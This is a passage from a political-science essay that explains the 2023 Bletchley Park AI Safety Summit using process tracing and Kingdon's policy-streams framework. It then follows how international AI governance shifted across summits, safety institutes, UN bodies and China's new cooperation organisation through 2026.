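Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single event. They test competing explanations by looking for evidence, usually in the order in which things happened, that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts these tests by whether an explanation has to pass them and whether passing is enough to establish it.

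Suppose detectives are investigating the theft of a painting. The thief must have been in the city that night, so anyone who was elsewhere is innocent. This is a necessary test, which Collier calls a "hoop" test, but thousands of people pass it. A clear recording of one person taking the painting is a decisive test, because it shows that this person is guilty and everyone else is innocent. Most evidence is less conclusive. If detectives find the painting in a suspect's flat, the suspect is probably guilty, but failing to find it there does not prove innocence.

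In a note added in 2019, Collier recommends newer methods that treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree. For example, a researcher might start by treating company influence and state interests as the only possible explanations of the summit, and as equally likely. The researcher might put the chance that Sunak met AI executives beforehand at 90% if companies drove the summit and 60% if Britain was pursuing its own standing. Learning of the meeting would then raise the probability of company influence only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). A company memo proposing the summit before any official had thought of it might have a 30% chance of existing under the first explanation and 3% under the second. Finding that memo would raise the probability of company influence from 50% to 91%.

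### Seven accounts and five questions

The entries below are inferences from each theory, and a dash means that the account has no particular answer.

| Account | Why 2023? | Why Britain? | Why extreme risks? | Why did the US and China both sign? | Why a declaration and not rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | After ChatGPT, warnings reached a willing leader | Sunak took up the idea | Advocates with access had a story ready | — | The acceptable proposals bound nobody |
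| Punctuated equilibrium | AI's policy image changed, but the theory gives no date | — | The new image stressed danger | The host chose a small group and an easy text | Friction makes binding steps rarest |
| Focusing event | ChatGPT became known everywhere at once | — | Weak, because the release did no visible damage | Both had seen the same event | Interest fades before laws are ready |
| State interests | Weak alone, stronger with an EU law approaching | Standing after Brexit | The subject accused no government | Signing cost little | Powers avoid limits on themselves |
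| Securitisation | Leaders began to describe a threat | — | Extinction is the gravest threat | The danger was common to all | Weak, because the theory expects exceptional measures |
| Company influence | Executives met Sunak in May | They thought Britain could lead | Future dangers cost them less than present harms | — | Companies preferred voluntary testing |
| Expert communities | Scientists spoke out that spring | Some had access to Downing Street | It was their main concern | Weak, because experts disagreed | They disagreed about remedies too |

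### Why 2023

The British government changed its language within eight weeks. Ritchie and colleagues record that its white paper of 29 March said it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. On 24 May it published its joint statement with the three AI companies, which mentioned "existential threats" and called Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion".

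The white paper appeared in March, four months after ChatGPT's release, and the government had taken the chatbot into account. If the release alone had been enough to change officials' position, it should have done so by then. A defender of the focusing event account could reply that white papers take months to write. Britain's wish for standing cannot explain the change on its own either.

The warnings did become more numerous and prominent. The letter calling for a pause came out a week before the white paper, probably too late to affect it. A Conservative MP then cited the letter in Parliament, and Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely. According to the May statement, the G7 governments also agreed that AI safety would increasingly need international work. These could be the accompaniments that Kingdon thought an event needs, and they fit the expert account almost as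 well. However, the UK government still endorsed the white paper's approach in the May statement, so its attention had shifted by then but its regulatory policy had not.

Securitisation also passes a necessary test, because the threat language came before the summit was announced. But an earlier speech counts against the idea that a leader can create urgency at almost any time. In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Even allowing for his tone, he was a head of government raising extreme risks, and no policy followed immediately.

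### Why Britain

In the Blavatnik School of Government article, Ciaran Martin points out that Britain did not compete to host the summit, as countries do for the Olympic Games, and that the alternative was no summit. An account of the summit therefore has to explain why Britain offered to host and why larger powers went along with it.

State interests explain well why Britain wanted to host the summit, and they may also explain why other countries went along. Bloomberg reports that Sunak sought Biden's backing during his June visit to Washington. British AI companies had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a third of the Chinese figure and less than a tenth of the American one. Washington and Beijing may have thought Britain important enough to host but too small to threaten them, though this is a guess. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government judged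 in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that others had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead.

British officials gave a more practical reason. They argued that existing forums either dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three main forums. This gap explains why a new meeting made sense, but any country could have hosted one.

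### Why extreme risks and not present harms

In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray (2023) suggest that distant dangers may unite governments more easily than present disputes over copyright or election disinformation. The discussions at Bletchley give this some support. CSIS observed that delegates seemed to limit their discussion of cyberattacks to those by non-state groups, although many specialists in Washington worry mainly about China. Biological weapons were another easy subject, because every country present had already joined the treaty that bans them.

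The public record gives no sign that British officials chose extreme risks as the summit's subject in order to bring rivals together. If that was their reason, they should have had the rivals in mind when they chose. The government spoke of "the most significant risks" when it announced the summit in June, but publicly confirmed China's invitation only in September. Officials may have planned the invitation much earlier. It is at least as likely, though, that Sunak's advisers were already worried about extreme risks and then found that the subject suited a mixed audience.

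Hall and Ray also blame the influence of American technology companies for the neglect of present harms. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly argues that existential concerns often overshadowed the harms of corporate AI. Companies may well have benefited from this neglect, but that does not show that they caused it. Not all executives at the summit encouraged alarm. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, told Perrigo and other journalists that he saw no evidence of catastrophic harm from models the size of GPT-4.

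The American government openly contested the summit's subject. On the first day, Harris (2023) gave a speech away from the summit, at the US embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and proposed that AI safety cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Martin thought the speech left no doubt that Washington was focused on practical measures.

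The declaration did include present harms. Amba Kak told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have widened late in the process, which she welcomed. So the British government, supported by some experts and companies, made extreme risks central but could not keep other subjects out. This is a problem for any account in which one group controlled the agenda.

### Why the United States and China both signed

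The American record fits the interest account closely. Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit opened, and Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on the first day. She said she intended US domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) presents her announcements as demonstrating American leadership. At the summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called for global solutions but added that "we will compete as nations".

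Observers disagreed about whether the United States was undermining the summit or responding to it. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". Martin suggested that the summit had acted as a "forcing function", a deadline that made the United States act. A British official said that the US government had told Britain about its institute months earlier and that the two governments had planned to announce it during the summit. Both governments had reason to deny any tension, so this statement is weak evidence about their relations. It is somewhat better evidence that the summit influenced the date of the announcement, but it does not show that the institute's existence depended on the summit.

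China's invitation was controversial in Britain, particularly after police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued in HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* that Britain could not protect its public while excluding a leading AI nation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* reports that Truss wrote to Sunak, her successor, that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything it agreed. She also cited the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from British 5G networks, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

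The quarrel shows a weakness in the interest account. Truss and Sunak led the same party and country within a year of each other, yet reached opposite conclusions about what was in Britain's interest. A theorist who looks only at the final decision can always say that it served the country best.

The quarrel does not explain why China accepted the invitation. Sunak's team had been unsure that it would. Hall and Ray write that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, although nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. China would have gained little from these meetings if it had wanted only to be seen at the summit. But one would expect Wu to attend them whether China wanted influence, information or simply equal treatment.

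### Why a declaration and not rules

Milligan and Deutsch reported that officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. Most of the arguments that participants described therefore came too late to explain why the text is so mild. One was over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough room to settle it.

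The reported passages of the October draft contain no enforceable limits on companies, and there is no public sign that governments removed any during negotiations. This makes friction among states a less direct explanation than punctuated equilibrium theory would suggest. British officials may have left rules out because they expected other governments to refuse. But the minister for AI, Jonathan Berry, confirmed during the summit that they were not planning rules at home either.

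The interest and company accounts fit this restraint, as does Sunak's own explanation that the state had to be able to test models before it could regulate them. The public record of his actions cannot show which reason mattered most to him.

### How participants and institutes judged it

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attended the closed final session. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the result "a major diplomatic achievement" and wrote that the startling speed of AI progress had driven delegates to act. Carnegie staff had argued for an expert panel and for testing models before release, and had helped sketch the idea of an institute. This is evidence that outside advocates had proposals ready, as Kingdon would expect, but it also means Cuéllar was partly assessing his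 own organisation's work.

He also wrongly listed China among the signatories of a commitment to test models before release. Even participants can misreport who agreed to what, so researchers should not rely on their recollections alone.

Others were less impressed. A Lowy Institute article dismissed the declaration as "commonplace platitudes". Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, said most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Martin thought the event was "more a conference than a summit", but valued the deadlines that later meetings would impose on governments and companies. Gill placed the package at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Gill was comparing the event with prior expectations, while the Lowy Institute article was assessing the substance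 of the text.

### Without ChatGPT, or with another prime minister

The record before November 2022 is the best evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT. Britain already wanted to lead, a Lords committee had recommended a summit, and Johnson had given his warning at the UN. A section at the end of the government's 2021 national AI strategy had proposed future work on catastrophic risks. None of this led to a summit. It therefore seems unlikely that Britain would have held one focused on extreme risks in 2023 without ChatGPT.

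Sunak became prime minister only weeks before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all the evidence from before ChatGPT therefore also predates him, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The white paper helps a little, because it announced no change of course even though Sunak was in office and ChatGPT was already famous. Another model might also have had the same effect later. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and would probably have attracted great attention even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

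Another prime minister might well have changed the guest list. Truss's letter suggests that she would not have invited China, although it is easier to criticise an invitation out of office than in it. Another leader also might not have held a summit at all. Gill thought beforehand that it was unlikely to win votes, and that Sunak may have wanted a legacy or sincerely believed in the issue. But an observer quoted in GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder* thought Sunak needed a success to help his political fortunes. If Gill is right, a leader with more ordinary electoral motives might have left AI to the ministry.

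Other international work would have continued. The G7 was already discussing AI in May, before Sunak announced his summit, and the UN set up an advisory body in October. Cuéllar credits the summit with spurring both, but the G7's work began too early for that to be the whole explanation. Sunak's distinctive contribution was more likely bringing the United States and China together on frontier risks.

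A different leader would not necessarily have produced binding rules. Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later the government had not delivered it, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one possible reason was fear of losing American investment. This supports the view that Britain's economic position limited what any prime minister would do, and makes Sunak's personal preference a less complete explanation.

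### Where the accounts compete

Collier also warns in a 2019 note that rival explanations can be compatible. The multiple streams framework best explains the summit's timing, because it can show why old ambitions and warnings led to action only in 2023. State interests best explain why Britain offered to host and why the United States and China signed. A researcher can accept both explanations, since a government may have a lasting interest in a summit and still need a particular moment to hold one.

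Explanations of the summit's content are more contested. Experts or companies may have persuaded Sunak that extreme risks mattered, or he may have chosen the subject himself and recruited people who agreed. All three could have contributed, but each implies a different order of events, and the public record contains too little about the weeks between the white paper and the June announcement to establish which order is right.

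Several documents would help.

- *Downing Street papers from March to June 2023.* A plan for a summit on extreme risks dated before the meeting of 24 May would weaken the claim that the executives suggested it. Advice from scientists in the same file would strengthen the expert account.
- *Company records.* Notes of that meeting, or proposals that executives sent beforehand, could show whether officials adopted the companies' definition of the problem.
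- *Governments' comments on the October draft.* These would show who weakened the warning about loss of control, and whether anyone asked for stronger duties.
- *American papers on the executive order.* If the White House brought the order forward because of the summit, Martin's "forcing function" would be more than a plausible description.
- *Chinese instructions to the delegation.* Outsiders infer China's motives from a speech, a signature and a seat in a closed meeting. Instructions from Beijing might show whether officials there were worried about frontier AI, wanted a say in its rules, or saw a cheap opportunity to avoid exclusion.

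## How AI was redefined and moved between forums after 2023

The countries at Bletchley Park promised to meet again but did not settle the topic of later meetings. Each new host could choose the title, the guests and the first draft, and so could change AI's policy image. Meanwhile, other international bodies were taking up AI with their own policy images. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that images and venues change together, as they did after 2023.

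### From safety to action to impact

| Summit | Title | Host's themes | Time since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from frontier AI | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Over 6 months |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Nearly 9 months |
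| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress | 12 months |
| Geneva, planned for June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | 16 months |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. They dropped "safety" from the summit's title and made it one of three themes. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration. A larger group of ministers signed a second text, which China did not sign, although it attended.

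Yet the Seoul summit addressed extreme risk most specifically. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, records that 16 companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their AI. They also promised to define in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. The Bletchley Declaration had contained no such threshold. The commitments were voluntary and each company would set its own limit, but they show that a summit's title does not reliably indicate what it covers.

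France had chosen the word "action" for the Paris summit's title before Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, so the change of US government cannot explain it. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, listed safety among several desirable qualities, such as openness and transparency. It gave more space to access, work and the environment, and did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

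The American and British governments gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), Vice President JD Vance made clear in Paris that the American priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Rachovitsa sees Britain's refusal as part of a turn towards the new American priorities. The timing supports this reading, but the stated objections were nearly opposite, since Vance thought people worried too much about danger and Britain thought the text neglected one kind of it. This difference does not rule out Rachovitsa's reading, because a government that wanted to please Washington would still have looked for a more respectable reason to give in public.

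India was the first host from the Global South, a common label for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its organisers asked what AI could do for people, and made safety the subject of one of seven working groups. Basu reports that the American delegation instead promoted American "dominance" of the AI stack, the layers of technology from chips upwards on which AI services depend. Both governments treated AI mainly as something countries needed to obtain, but India focused on how poorer countries would get it, and the United States on who would sell it to them.

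The plans for the Geneva summit bring safety back in a mild form. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority concerns how people use AI, whereas the Bletchley Declaration also covered what the most capable models might do. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about six million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026).

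The interval between summits has grown every time. This may mean leaders feel less urgency, or that larger events take longer to organise.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that in texts from the UN, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), the G7 and other bodies, governments nearly always describe AI as both an opportunity and a risk. The Bletchley Declaration also contains both descriptions, with "enormous global opportunities" alongside the possibility of catastrophe. A later host could therefore change the emphasis without any government having to renounce the declaration or contradict anything else it had signed. Critics of nuclear power had a harder task in the cases Baumgartner and Jones studied, because they had to replace a favourable image with an unfavourable one.

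Natorski also finds that these texts treat the spread of AI as inevitable. On this view, governments can manage AI or miss out on it, but they cannot stop it. A pause does not fit this view, which may be one reason the idea disappeared completely from official texts.

### Safety becomes security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Rachovitsa's distinction, security means protecting AI systems from attackers and malicious users, while safety covers the whole range of intended and unintended harm to people and society.

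The vocabulary changed as well as the names. In its public material, the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes. The American standards agency told scientists who worked with its centre to delete "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

Rachovitsa's conclusion that both bodies now deal only with security risks seems too strong for Britain. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment is a safety problem even when no attacker is involved. Biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the main worries at Bletchley, also count as security risks. In Britain, the change of name mostly excluded bias and other everyday harms, which Vice President Harris had wanted to include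 in 2023, rather than extreme risks.

The same dispute arose in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had created in 2024 to share resources and test models together. Rachovitsa reports that the United States and Britain proposed a new name and the other members rejected it. The director of South Korea's institute objected that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025, however, the members dropped "safety" from this name too, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members continued to study how to test advanced models.

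### AI in 714 official documents

Titles and speeches are weak evidence of how an image changed. In *Moving beyond competition*, a University of Cambridge policy paper, Turobov, Coyle and Harding analysed 714 documents on AI from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help code the texts and group the codes into themes, then reviewed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

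They describe three phases. From 2016 to 2018 the organisations were optimistic, and each saw AI in terms of its own work: development at the UN, security at NATO, trade at the WTO and policy coordination at the OECD. From 2019 to 2021 the organisations focused more on complications. The OECD emphasised trust, and NATO developed ethical principles for military AI. From 2022 the organisations tried to balance innovation with governance.

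At the UN, general hopes that AI would serve the "global good" gave way to positions on specific issues, such as autonomous weapons, gender and digital sovereignty. WTO documents increasingly reflected a conflict between promoting innovation and protecting national interests. One passage lists secure supplies, access to sensitive information, and critical technologies such as robotics and AI as government concerns.

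If the phases are right, these organisations had already begun to portray AI more cautiously before ChatGPT appeared, which would count against the idea that a single event transformed AI's image. But each phase covers about three years, and a sudden change in, say, December 2022 would look much like a gradual one when averaged over 2022 to 2024. Telling the two apart would require yearly counts of each theme.

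Turobov and colleagues also conclude that the four organisations' approaches complement one another and seldom conflict. That conclusion is doubtful if applied to governments, because officials write the organisations' documents to be acceptable to all members, so open conflict rarely appears in them. It is also not always clear whose view a document expresses. The paper attributes to the UN the position that weapons which select and kill people without human involvement are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", but the phrase is Secretary-General Guterres's, and the member states had not agreed to the ban he wanted.

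OECD documents make up just over half of the sample and UN documents less than a tenth. The sample omits the G7, the summits and China's initiatives. It also ends two months before the Seoul summit, so it provides a baseline for the move from safety to impact but no evidence about the move itself.

### The other forums

The table shows the main alternatives to the summits. Most of these bodies mention both benefits and risks, so the table's descriptions of how they portray AI are simplifications.

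| Forum | Main supporters | Leading image of AI | How it decides | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven large, wealthy democracies | Advanced systems that need responsible developers | Members agree on a voluntary code for companies | Companies have sent in their first reports |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | A source of growth that depends on trust | Members adopt recommendations by consensus | It runs the reporting scheme for the G7's code |
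| Council of Europe | European governments and some partners | A possible threat to human rights and democracy | A treaty binds the states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| UN scientific panel | UN leaders and many developing countries | A subject that needs shared evidence | Forty experts summarise research but cannot prescribe policy | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 |
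| UN global dialogue | UN leaders, China and many developing countries | A means of development that all countries should help govern | Governments discuss but make no binding decisions | First meeting in July 2026 |
| Network of national institutes | Britain, South Korea and other countries with such institutes | A technology to measure and test | Members organise joint tests | New name since December 2025 |
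| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, Russia and many developing countries | A capability that countries should share | Little is publicly known | 38 founding members, not yet fully operational in November 2026 |

These forums are connected. The G7 drew up its code of conduct through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the code, and according to Rachovitsa, many of the first companies to report were among the 16 that had made the promise in Seoul. Companies that had made a one-off pledge at a summit thus came to report regularly to a permanent organisation, whose staff can remind them to do so.

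The Council of Europe's treaty is the only instrument in the table that can bind states. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, applies chiefly to public authorities and those acting for them, and gives governments considerable freedom over how to deal with other companies. It also exempts national security. The forum with the strongest legal instrument therefore gave extreme risk only a small part in its image of AI.

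In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Schneider promises that Switzerland's 2027 summit will build on the four earlier ones and try to bring together the work of the UN, the OECD and other bodies. That aim suits a country that hosts many international organisations, but it leaves open which image of AI the combined work would adopt.

### States outside Bletchley turn to the UN

Most countries did not attend the Bletchley Park summit. In its 2024 final report, the UN's advisory body on AI compared seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Natorski calls this a paradox because hundreds of guides and principles existed, but only a few states took part continuously in the most important work.

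The obvious alternative was the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. This non-binding agreement called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the Assembly set up both a year later. The first dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026), compared with about 150 people at the Bletchley summit.

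This only partly resembles venue shifting. Luc Gnacadja went elsewhere after he met resistance in the desertification convention, whereas the states missing from Bletchley had not lost an argument there. Guterres had also formed his advisory body before the summit, so the UN would probably have taken up AI even if Britain had invited everyone.

Exclusion also cannot explain why China prefers the UN, because China was at Bletchley. According to Basu, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution in 2024 that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a group of 80 countries and UN bodies on AI capacity-building. Basu thinks Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. On this account, the shift to the UN owed much to China, a powerful insider, seeking allies among the excluded states. Drafts and sponsors' notes from the negotiations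 on the compact would show how much of the initiative came from the excluded states.

### Wiaterek's case for using the window

In *New Global Governance Window*, written while the UN's advisory body was still working on its final report, Wiaterek used Kingdon's framework to examine whether excluded states had an opportunity they could use. The essay argues that the Global South could use the "AI moment", when governments everywhere were discussing AI, to gain a place in decisions about it.

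Wiaterek's argument starts from the economist Amartya Sen's idea that development means expanding people's freedoms. If foreign companies and governments decide how AI works and what rules apply to it, people elsewhere have fewer real choices, even if the technology makes them richer. Wiaterek therefore considers exclusion from these decisions a harm in itself.

Wiaterek argued that the UN's interim report had helped to define exclusion as a problem, and that political interest was high, with the advisory body inviting comments. The policy stream was the weakest of the three, because nobody had worked out what fair participation would look like. Wiaterek recommended that governments in the Global South form coalitions, invest in skills, data and computing power, and take part in the new initiatives, including the safety summits. Wiaterek urged them to act quickly, because institutions are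 easier to influence while they are new, and because exclusion is harder to turn back into a problem once people regard it as a normal condition.

Wiaterek raises good objections to the essay's own argument, and admits that it may be overconfident that a policy window exists. Developing countries have demanded more say in international organisations since the 1960s, through the Group of 77 at the UN, with little success. The Global South is also not a single bloc, and coalitions of countries with different interests may not last.

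Later events support the argument about access better than the argument about power. Many more countries could take part, because India hosted a summit and the UN dialogue was open to nearly every government. But neither forum has authority over AI companies. Wiaterek was also right that the policy stream was the weak point, and China was one of the governments that made a proposal.

### China's new organisation

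Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the organisation is independent, follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The first members included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*.

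Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

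In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new body. Dozens have since done so, but the 38 signatories are only about a fifth of the UN's membership, and signing committed them to very little. Basu expected China to use the organisation to agree on positions with its partners before debates at the UN. That would be venue shifting in the usual sense, with China using the smaller body to prepare decisions in the larger one.

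The organisation differs from Bletchley most in its image of AI. Veronika Blablová observes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the organisation treats safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. In this image, the main danger is exclusion from AI. President Xi accordingly offered 5,000 training places over five years, which appeals to a government with few AI specialists more than a warning about superintelligence would.

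Experts disagree about how much the organisation will matter. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that it can make state control of information seem normal by training officials and setting technical standards, even if it never replaces other forums. Blablová thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. Both could be right, because a loose set of training courses might still spread Chinese standards. Very little is known about the organisation's funding or procedures, so for now Blablová's description fits the evidence better.

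Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling the new body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. As a Chinese state news agency, Xinhua had good reason to select his warmest remarks, but his presence alone suggests that the UN's leadership preferred to stay on good terms with the organisation.

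### The United States and smaller groups

The American government moved in the other direction. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. That autumn the United States signed separate technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's analysis, which describes the American approach as export controls and exclusive small groups. The institute is hardly neutral, since it contrasts this approach with an open and inclusive Chinese model, but its description of American methods is broadly accurate.

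There are good reasons to prefer small groups. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that allies with similar economic and security interests can cooperate most deeply, and that larger forums have less common ground. The Biden administration also used a small group in 2023, when it joined the testing agreement at Bletchley that left out China.

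Forum size only partly explains Washington's choices. In 2024 the United States sponsored its own AI resolution in the General Assembly, the largest forum available, and Kerry and colleagues note that the United States and China supported each other's texts. Basu reports that in early 2026 the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. If Washington wanted only small meetings with like-minded countries, it would have had good reason to stay.

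A US preference for settings where it can set the terms explains more of this record. In a bilateral negotiation, the United States can offer chips or access to its market and ask for something in return. In a coalition that works by consensus, it may have to accept language it dislikes. This explanation extends the interest account by adding that a powerful state can choose its venue as well as its position.

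The coalition carried on without the Americans. Switzerland chaired it in 2026, and the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for it at the UN dialogue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside governments. La Télé reported that Rösti warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. The coalition, like the Council of Europe, treated AI as a danger to rights and democracy.

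### Whether competition between forums prevented rules

One reading of this history is that the number of forums prevented binding rules. A government that dislikes a strong text in one body can say that another body is more suitable, and hosts who want every important country to attend have a reason to offer an undemanding text. Poorer countries cannot afford to send experts to every forum, and many declarations divide the attention that might have produced one treaty.

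On the second reading, having many forums kept AI governance on the agenda. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They think a central agency would be premature because no single body could keep up with the technology, while several forums can try different approaches at once and the others can continue when some fail.

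They published this on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and events tested it almost immediately. After the Paris statement, the leaders' texts contained little about extreme risk. But shortly before the summit, Bengio and about 100 other experts had published the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. A second edition followed a year later. The institutes also continued their joint tests. Rachovitsa writes that Britain co-led the second and third rounds and that the United States did not take part.

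The comparison with the internet is imperfect because it assumes that the connections fail independently. Suppose each of four forums has a 50% chance of dropping extreme risk from its agenda in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four drop it is 1 in 16, but if they all follow the most powerful member, the chance is 1 in 2, the same as with a single forum. The real situation lay between the two. The change of government in Washington affected the summits, the American institute and the network within a year, but it did not stop the scientific report or the UN's work.

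The first reading depends on a binding rule on frontier AI having otherwise been possible, and there is little evidence that it was. No forum had such a rule ready to adopt, and a government that rejects central control of AI would also have blocked it if there had been only one forum. European governments and their partners also completed a treaty in 2024, when the number of forums was growing fastest. Negotiating records would support the reading if they showed a government opposing a clause on the grounds that another body was dealing with the matter.

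The evidence therefore better supports the second reading, although what survived was modest. Discussion of extreme risk moved from leaders' declarations to scientists and testing institutes, who can produce evidence and methods but cannot impose rules. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream continued after much of the politics stream had turned to other aspects of AI. Specialists had more time to develop the kind of proposal that was missing in 2023, but they still needed political leaders to support it.

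## Whether policy windows can be forecast

Specialists with a proposal for frontier AI would like to know when leaders will next be ready to consider it. If they could forecast policy windows, they could have drafts and allies ready in time. Such a forecast can make three different claims:

- A window will open.
- Advocates will use it to get leaders to take up their proposal.
- Governments will respond with a binding agreement.

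Suppose a binding agreement on frontier AI requires an open window. If a window has a 50% chance of opening next year, advocates have a 30% chance of using an open window, and a used window has a 10% chance of producing an agreement, then the chance of an agreement is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%. If the chance of a window rose to 90%, the chance of an agreement would still be only 2.7%. Someone could therefore forecast windows very well and still know little about whether a treaty will follow. As Cairney and Zahariadis summarise, Kingdon warns that most windows close unused, so there is reason for caution about predicting an agreement even when a window can safely be predicted.

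### Recognising a window in advance

Most users of the framework start from a policy that passed and look for an election or accident shortly before it. A forecaster has to judge in advance which elections and accidents will lead to major change, and most of them do not.

Research on international organisations has a similar problem, because it mostly attributes major change to sudden shocks. Manulak (2022), in the *Introduction* to *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, observes that institutional change often "serves as the proof that a shock is indeed a shock". Researchers cannot use a shock to predict change if they can recognise the shock only by the change that followed.

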